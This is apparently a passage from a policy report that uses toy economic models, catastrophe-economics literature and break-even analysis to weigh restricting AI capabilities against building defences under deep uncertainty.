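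Surveys are bad at measuring the average loss when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare events account for much of the total. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 attacks cost £500,000 and one costs £1 billion, so that the true average is about £1.5 million. A survey of 200 randomly chosen victims would probably include none of the £1 billion attacks, and would then put the average at £500,000.

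| Billion-pound losses in the sample | Chance | Average in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | £0.5 million |
| One | 16% | £5.5 million |
| Two or more | 2% | At least £10.5 million |

No possible survey result is close to the true average of £1.5 million. The survey will probably report a third of that, and if it happens to include a disaster, its average will be nearly four times too high. The median, the loss of the victim in the middle, will be £500,000 in almost every survey. A small firm can use that figure to plan for an ordinary attack, but it is of very little use to a government estimating the country's expected losses.

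Surveys don't choose victims at random. They miss some of the worst cases because companies that went out of business can't answer, and they may miss some of the mildest because companies that stopped an attack within minutes don't always think of it as an incident. Survey averages may also differ because some include ransoms and others don't.

Many surveys come from firms that sell security products or backup software, which benefit if recovery looks expensive. Without inventing any data, a seller could get a high figure by surveying customers who came to it after a serious attack, or by putting the mean in its headline instead of a much lower median. These choices tend to exaggerate the cost of an ordinary attack, while a small sample usually misses the rare, very expensive attacks and so underestimates the average. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

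Future disasters could cost more than any past one. More than 5,000 British organisations lost money because one carmaker stopped production. An attack on software that many carmakers use could stop all of them at once, and no survey of earlier victims would include a loss of that kind. Estimating it requires a model of which companies depend on which systems, like the CMC's scenarios, and the estimate will be only as accurate as the model's assumptions.

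### Harm that recovery can't undo

JLR could restart its factories and rebuild its systems after the attack, which the CMC said "has not endangered lives", ITPro reports. An attack on a hospital could delay urgent treatment and lead to deaths, which recovery spending can't reverse.

Recovery spending is therefore worth at most the value of the damage it can repair. Suppose an attack causes £50 million of repairable damage and ten deaths, and society would pay £2 million to prevent a death. The total harm is £70 million, and even an instant, free recovery after the deaths would leave the £20 million of harm from those deaths. With 1,000 deaths, the total would be £2.05 billion, and the same recovery would remove only about 2 per cent of it.

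Fast recovery can save lives while the harm continues. If a hospital's systems would otherwise be down for ten days, and delays to treatment would cause deaths throughout that time, restoring the systems on day two prevents most of those deaths, while restoring them on day nine prevents few. An analyst should count the lives saved by quick recovery as a benefit of preparation, since a hospital that starts looking for its backups only after the outage begins will probably not be ready to restore its systems by day two.

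*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models AI agents that take consequential actions in finance and elsewhere, and proves that detection and reversal cannot replace prevention when the harm is irreversible. The proof assumes that no review can intercept the harmful action in time. This is reasonable for harm that happens in seconds, but less so for an outbreak that grows over weeks, where most of the deaths come after the outbreak could first have been detected.

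Detection prevents only part of the harm. Nascimento de Lima and colleagues estimate that five days' extra warning prevents 15 deaths per 100,000 people, but another 134 still die. More warning would presumably save more people, but it gets more expensive with each week, and it can't help those infected before the alarm.

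## How far does the best mix move when the estimates change?

Many of the estimates in the preceding sections could be wrong by a factor of ten. Some errors of that size would barely change what a government should do, while some much smaller ones could reverse the best policy. A model with invented numbers helps show which errors matter, because we can change an estimate, solve the model again and calculate the cost of having acted on the wrong estimate.

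### A model with two choices

As before, r is the strictness of restriction, d is the level of defence, and T is the sum of the remaining harm and the costs. Suppose that

T = 100e^(−ar − bd) + kr²/2 + md²/2

The exponential term is the remaining harm. With no restriction or defence it equals 100, which could stand for $100 million a year. The numbers a and b describe how well restriction and defence work. If a is 1, each unit of restriction removes 63 per cent of the harm that would otherwise remain. The other terms are the costs of restriction and defence. Their marginal costs are kr and md, so each further unit costs more than the one before.

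Let a and b be 1, and k and m be 10. At the best mix, the marginal cost of each measure equals the marginal harm it prevents, so 10r = 10d = 100e^(−r − d). The solution is r = d ≈ 1.10. The table shows how the best mix changes if restriction costs more. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| k | Best r | Best d | Remaining harm | Cost of restriction | Cost of defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
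| 10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 11.0 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 23.2 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 13.4 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 26.9 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 1.64 | 16.4 | 1.3 | 13.5 | 31.3 |

When restriction becomes ten times as expensive, the best amount of it falls by 85 per cent, but the best level of defence rises by only about half. A government that doesn't know k should therefore be much less sure about how much to restrict than about how much to defend. The 1.10 units of defence are worth buying at any of these values of k.

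This also helps explain Sytsma's advice to use the time gained through controls to build downstream defences. If keeping a capability from a growing number of actors gets more expensive every year, k rises and the best mix moves down the table. Defences built early will still be useful then.

A fall in the cost of defence also changes the best restriction. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5.1 would cost 25 per cent less than Fable 5 for typical work, and up to 45 per cent less for long tasks that use many tools. If defence consisted entirely of such tasks, m would fall from 10 to 5.5. The best mix would then be 0.87 units of restriction and 1.58 of defence. In practice the effect would be smaller, because defenders also have to pay staff to check and install fixes.

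### What does a wrong estimate cost?

The cost of an error, which economists call regret, is the total under the chosen policy minus the lowest possible total. A government that believed k was 10 would choose the balanced mix from the table, with 1.10 units of each measure. If it believed k was 100, it would choose the defence-heavy mix, with 0.16 units of restriction and 1.64 of defence.

| True situation | Waste from balanced mix | Waste from defence-heavy mix |
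|---|---|---|
| k = 10, b = 1 | 0 | 6.9 |
| k = 100, b = 1 | 46.6 | 0 |
| k = 10, b = 0.2 | 6.7 | 42.6 |
| k = 100, b = 0.2 | 26.3 | 8.8 |

If k is really 100, the restriction in the balanced mix costs 61 instead of 6. That brings the total to 78, when the best mix would total 31. The opposite mistake wastes only about 7, because a government that wrongly thinks restriction is expensive will restrict too little but still have strong defences.

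Judging by the rows with b = 1, a government in doubt should restrict too little rather than too much, but only if defence works as well as expected. When b is 0.2, a unit of defence removes 18 per cent of the remaining harm instead of 63. That could happen if a government paid for thousands of patches that few organisations installed. If restriction is also cheap, the defence-heavy mix leaves 61 units of harm and wastes about 43. Neither error is always safer, so anyone who recommends leaning one way has to say which estimate they trust more.

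Small errors matter much less than large ones. If k is 20 instead of 10, the balanced mix wastes 2.4, about a twentieth of what it wastes when k is 100. Near the best mix, a little too much of one measure wastes almost nothing, because the extra harm it prevents nearly offsets its extra cost. Analysts can therefore leave many factor-of-two disagreements unresolved and concentrate on the estimates that could be wrong by a factor of ten.

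### What is it worth to find out?

Suppose that b is 1 and a government thinks k is equally likely to be 10 or 100. If it has to choose now, it should use the average k of 55, because the expected cost depends only on that average. The best mix is then 0.29 units of restriction and 1.57 of defence, with an expected total cost of 30.2. This mix is much closer to the defence-heavy policy, because too much restriction is very costly if k turns out to be 100. The midpoint of the two original policies would have 0.63 units of restriction.

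If the government could learn k before choosing, its total would be 23.2 or 31.3, averaging 27.2. The expected saving from learning k first, called the value of information, is therefore 3.0. In the dollar units above, the government should pay up to $3 million for each year that it can use the answer.

That figure isn't higher, despite the tenfold uncertainty in k, because the compromise policy already performs fairly well, wasting 5.2 if k is 10 and 0.8 if it is 100.

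A real study would also be worth less than perfect information. Suppose it is right 80 per cent of the time. The expected k is 28 after a result of 10 and 82 after a result of 100. Choosing the best mix for each result lowers the expected total from 30.2 to 29.6, so the study is worth 0.6, a fifth as much as perfect information. A study that couldn't change the policy would be worth nothing, however precisely it measured k.

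The same calculation can help decide what to study. If k were known to be 10 and b were equally likely to be 1 or 0.2, learning b would be worth 1.3. With these numbers, a funder with money for only one perfect study should choose the cost of restriction over the effectiveness of defence if both studies cost the same, though different odds could reverse that order.

### When can a small error reverse the policy?

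The best mix has changed gradually so far because each measure becomes more expensive as the government uses more of it. If every unit of a measure costs the same, there is no reason to combine the two measures.

Suppose that a unit of restriction costs 10, a unit of defence costs 9, and both remove the same share of the harm. The government should buy only defence, 2.41 units of it, which brings spending plus remaining harm to 30.7. If defence cost 11 instead, the government should buy only restriction, 2.30 units of it, for a total of 33.0. When the two measures differ in effectiveness, it should buy only the one with the higher ratio of effectiveness to price.

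A slightly wrong estimate can therefore reverse the whole policy, but how far the policy moves is a poor guide to how much the error costs. Using only restriction when defence costs 9 wastes 2.4, and the waste shrinks to zero as the prices of restriction and defence approach each other.

The best policy can also change abruptly when attackers respond to it. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, modelled a defender who can pay to find flaws before an attack, to repair the damage faster afterwards, or both. The attacker sees these investments and decides how hard to search for a way in. The defender should fund neither, one or both, depending on the costs. Enough spending can make the attack unprofitable, so the attacker gives up. The exponential formula used in this report leaves out deterrence, because each further unit of defence removes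 the same share of the remaining harm.

The cross-effect can cause a more expensive kind of reversal. It multiplies the cost of defence by 1 + gr, so if g is 2, one unit of restriction triples the cost of any given level of defence. With k back at 10, there are now two different mixes that are each better than any similar mix.

| | Restriction | Defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly restriction | 1.42 | 0.41 | 29.4 |
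| No restriction | 0 | 1.75 | 32.7 |

Such points are called local optima. The mix with more restriction is better, but a cautious government might never find it. If it starts with no restriction and tightens slowly, choosing the best defence at each step, its total rises from 32.7 to a peak of 34.2 when r is about 0.26. The government might well conclude that restriction does more harm than good and stop there. It would have to continue to about 1.42 to get the benefit.

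The cost of restriction determines which mix is better. As k rises, the total for the mix with restriction rises, while the total without restriction stays at 32.7. The two are equal when k is about 14.4, where the best restriction drops from about 1.06 units to zero and the best defence jumps from 0.60 to 1.75. A government that underestimates k by just over 30 per cent can therefore choose restriction when defence alone would be better.

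The mistake wastes little near the switching point, but more further away. A government that believes k is 10 when it is 20 will choose the mix with 1.42 units of restriction, which wastes 6.8. Without the cross-effect, the same mistake wasted 2.4.

When restriction is cheap, a stronger cross-effect favours more restriction in this model. With k at 10, the best restriction rises from 1.10 units when g is 0 to 1.26 when g is 1 and 1.42 when g is 2. Even a little restriction makes defence much more expensive, so relying heavily on one measure is better than paying for both.

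The no-restriction policy is a local optimum only if g is above about 1.15. It is hard to say whether real values are that high. Mosk found that access to Mythos Preview more than doubled the number of flaws that large firms disclosed. If those firms spent no more than before, access roughly halved the cost of each disclosure, so withholding the model would double it. If withholding also removed 63 per cent of the harm, g would be about 1 for finding flaws. But finding flaws is only part of defence, and overloaded volunteers would lose almost nothing at first if the model were withheld. So g may be well below 1 for defence as a whole, although it could be much higher for a firm that relies on the model for all its security work.

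A developer can also lower g by exempting defenders from a restriction. With k at 10, lowering g from 2 to 1 saves 1.8, and lowering it to zero saves 6.2, which is a reason to value trusted access even if vetting is expensive. Anthropic presumably lowered g when it allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, since defenders no longer needed special access for that work.

### Have real costs changed that much?

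Anthropic reported in August that biology fallbacks had fallen by 85 per cent within two months of the model's launch, which reduced this part of the cost of restriction by the same proportion. If wrong blocks were the whole cost and the classifier still stopped as much harm, k might have fallen from 67 to 10.

With no cross-effect, the best restriction would then rise from 0.24 units to 1.10. The total would fall only from 30.6 to 29.0 if the developer kept its old policy, but to 23.2 if it tightened the restriction. Most of the benefit of a better classifier therefore comes from using it more, for example to cover dangerous subjects that were previously not worth blocking.

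In reality k probably fell by less, because the new safeguards still block professional research in subjects such as virology. In the earlier example of wrong blocks that cost users $70,000, lost research accounted for $50,000. An 85 per cent cut in the other $20,000 would lower the total cost by 24 per cent. In the model, k would fall from 67 to about 51, and the best restriction would rise only from 0.24 to 0.31.

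The fall in k could also hide a loss of protection, because a falls too if the classifier lets more harmful requests through. In this model, the cost of reaching a given level of protection is proportional to k/a². When k falls to 15 per cent of its old value, the update still lowers that cost as long as a falls by less than 61 per cent.

### What if the harm is catastrophic?

The harm with no policy, set at 100 so far, may be the least certain number. If it is really 1,000, the best mix without a cross-effect is 1.96 units each of restriction and defence, with a total of 58.3. The best policy is less than twice as strong, although the harm is ten times as large, because each further unit costs more and removes less harm. A government that assumes 100 when the truth is 1,000 ends up with a total 64 above the lowest possible, compared with 17 above if it assumes 1,000 when the truth is 100.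 This supports some caution when losses are heavy-tailed, but an excess of 17 is still large relative to a lowest possible total of 23.

Some of the harm may also be irreversible. Nagaraj and Lee model this case with purely illustrative numbers. Suppose that defence cannot reduce 30 of the original 100 units of harm, while restriction can reduce all 100. With k at 10, the best mix changes from 1.10 units of each measure to 1.46 of restriction and 0.76 of defence. With k at 100, the best amount of restriction roughly doubles, from 0.16 to 0.34. Irreversible harm therefore justifies more restriction, but the best amount still falls as k rises.

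Adding up harm and costs in dollars also assumes that a dollar is worth the same whatever happens. That assumption is reasonable for an attack on a carmaker, but not for a disaster that makes everyone much poorer. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) studies how a society should choose between policies against several disasters of that size.

They measure the benefit of a policy by willingness to pay, the largest share of its consumption that society would give up permanently to avert a disaster. The cost is the share it would actually have to give up. In their simplest example, two disasters will each halve future consumption unless society averts them. Society would give up 40 per cent of its consumption to avert one, and averting each costs 35 per cent. Each policy is worthwhile on its own, but society would give up only 60 per cent to avert both. Once it has averted one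 disaster, averting the other is worth only a third of its remaining consumption, less than the 35 per cent it costs. Society should therefore avert just one, and it doesn't matter which.

The reason is that each sacrifice makes people poorer, so the next one hurts more. How much more depends on risk aversion, η, which describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. For values of η above 1, Martin and Pindyck convert the willingness to pay w and the cost τ of each policy into units of welfare:

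B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1

Society should choose the set of policies that maximises (1 + ΣB) / Π(1 + K), where B is each policy's benefit and K is its cost. Martin and Pindyck summarise this as "benefits add, costs multiply". After society has adopted a policy with benefit B₁, another is worthwhile only if its benefit-cost ratio, B₂/K₂, exceeds 1 + B₁, whereas a simple cost-benefit test would require only that the ratio exceed 1.

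Choosing the best policy first and then adding others can also fail. Suppose policy X has B = 1 and K = 0.5, while policies Y and Z each have B = 0.6 and K = 0.25. X scores highest alone, at 1.33. All three together score 1.37, but Y and Z without X score 1.41, so X should not be in the set.

Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to seven disasters, using what they call rough numbers.

| Disaster | Expected events per year | Cost of averting | Willingness to pay (η = 2) | Avert? (η = 2) | Willingness to pay (η = 4) | Avert? (η = 4) |
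|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 0.02 | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.004 | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 0.17 | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 0.14 | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

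Willingness to pay exceeds the cost of every policy here, so each would pass a simple cost-benefit test. Yet society should reject two of the seven when η is 2 and three when it is 4. Averting bioterrorism is barely worthwhile when η is 2 and not worthwhile when it is 4, even though willingness to pay for it rises. The mega-virus policy is worthwhile at both values, and willingness to pay for it is so far above its cost that large errors in the estimates would not change that.

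These results assume that the disasters are independent. If one AI restriction reduced the risk of both an engineered virus and nuclear terrorism, the two would count as a single disaster under Martin and Pindyck's method, with one cost and a combined benefit. Assessing the restriction separately for each would undervalue it. Most of the measures in the preceding sections cost far too little to make a whole society poorer, so they don't raise the benefit that other measures need to be worthwhile. A rule that gave up much of the economic benefit of AI might raise it.

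### How much should society spend on extinction risk?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers the extreme case in which AI kills everyone. Jones starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value preventing a death. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent and gave up about 4 per cent of GDP.

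In Jones's baseline model, AI poses a one-time 1 per cent risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. People care only about their own lives, not about future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the ten years.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP |
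|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Spending is highest when it is moderately effective, as in the Gordon-Loeb model of security spending.

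Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, including an extinction risk anywhere between zero and 2 per cent. The best spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was zero in 33 per cent of the runs and at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent. When the risk could be as high as 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP and the share of runs with no spending fell to 13 per cent.

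The 8.1 per cent is the average of the choices that would be best in each run if one knew the inputs. It is not a recommendation for someone who doesn't know them, because the best single choice under uncertainty can be far from that average, as the example with k at 10 or 100 showed. The random inputs are also assumptions, since nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars removes.

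The model has only one kind of spending, so it can't help a government divide its effort between restriction and defence. It also takes the development of AI as given and leaves out the benefits users would lose if the government restricted AI. A more modest result holds under most changes to the estimates, which is that a large budget is justified, even for people who care only about themselves, if the risk is near 1 per cent and money can reduce it appreciably.

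### Working backwards from a decision

When nobody can defend a probability, it may be easier to ask how high it would have to be. Break-even analysis finds the value of an unknown quantity at which a policy's benefits just equal its costs. For a policy that makes a disaster less damaging or less likely,

break-even probability = yearly cost ÷ (loss from the disaster × share of the expected loss prevented)

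Suppose a policy costs $50 million a year and would prevent half of the expected loss from a $1 trillion disaster. It breaks even if the yearly chance of the disaster is one in 10,000. People who think the chance is one in 1,000 and people who think it is one in 50 can agree on the policy without settling their dispute. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million will reject it.

RAND Europe used this method for DNA screening. Its break-even chance of a pandemic is about a sixteenth of the chance it assumed, so its conclusion would still hold if the assumed chance were about 16 times too high, provided the other inputs were right. But if screening stopped only half as many attacks as RAND Europe expects, the break-even chance would roughly double.

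When several values are unknown at once, we need a boundary instead of a single number. Jones derives a condition under which the best level of spending is zero. Solving that condition exactly, with the other baseline values unchanged, gives the smallest extinction risk that would justify any spending.

| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate | Break-even extinction risk |
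|---|---|
| 50% | 0.24% |
| 20% | 0.73% |
| 10% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 16% |

Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent should favour spending if spending a year's GDP would remove 20 per cent of the removable risk, but not if it would remove only 10 per cent. Two people who agree on the risk can therefore still disagree about the budget, because one of them doubts that anyone knows how to spend it well.

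Break-even analysis can't settle a decision when the plausible estimates lie on both sides of the break-even value. It does show which disagreement matters, and this is often narrower than the original one. With the cross-effect at g = 2, for instance, a government only has to decide whether k is above or below about 14.4, so it can ignore a dispute over whether k is 30 or 100.

### Do such models make guesses look like knowledge?

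Critics object that people treat a model's precise outputs as findings even when its inputs are guesses. Pindyck, who helped develop the theory of averting catastrophes, has criticized climate economics for this. A book review from the Independent Institute quotes his view that the functions linking temperature to lost GDP are "not based on any economic (or other) theory, nor on any empirical evidence". The exponential and the squares in the model above have no such basis either, and were chosen because they are easy to solve.

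Clymer and colleagues estimate how much harm an AI assistant adds despite its safeguards. They call their method a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. An official who approves a restriction without a model still judges its costs and benefits, but others can't check assumptions the official never states.

Choosing cautious inputs, a common response to uncertainty, can overstate the harm. The method multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. If an analyst doubles all three to be safe, the estimated harm is eight times too high. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and needlessly burdening companies. It is better to use the most likely values and show how the answer changes if they are wrong.

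Changing the inputs isn't enough, because the formula itself may be wrong. Suppose the remaining harm is 100/((1 + r)(1 + d)) instead of the exponential, so that each further unit of a measure removes a smaller share of the harm that is left. The costs stay the same, and there is no cross-effect.

| | Exponential harm | Alternative formula |
|---|---|---|
| Best r and d when k = 10 | 1.10 and 1.10 | 1.09 and 1.09 |
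| Best r and d when k = 100 | 0.16 and 1.64 | 0.26 and 1.39 |
| Waste from assuming k = 10 when it is 100 | 47 | 42 |
| Waste from assuming k = 100 when it is 10 | 7 | 8 |

The main results hardly change, so they don't depend on the exponential. The lowest possible total does change, from 23.2 to 34.8 when k is 10, so neither figure is suitable as a forecast.

The sudden reversal is less robust. With g at 2 and k at 10, the alternative formula has only one optimum, at about 1.1 units of restriction and 0.6 of defence. Zero restriction becomes a local optimum only when g exceeds about 3.3, compared with 1.15 under the exponential. A government worried about choosing the wrong kind of policy would therefore need to know both the size of the cross-effect and how quickly the returns to defence diminish, and hardly anyone has tried to measure the second.
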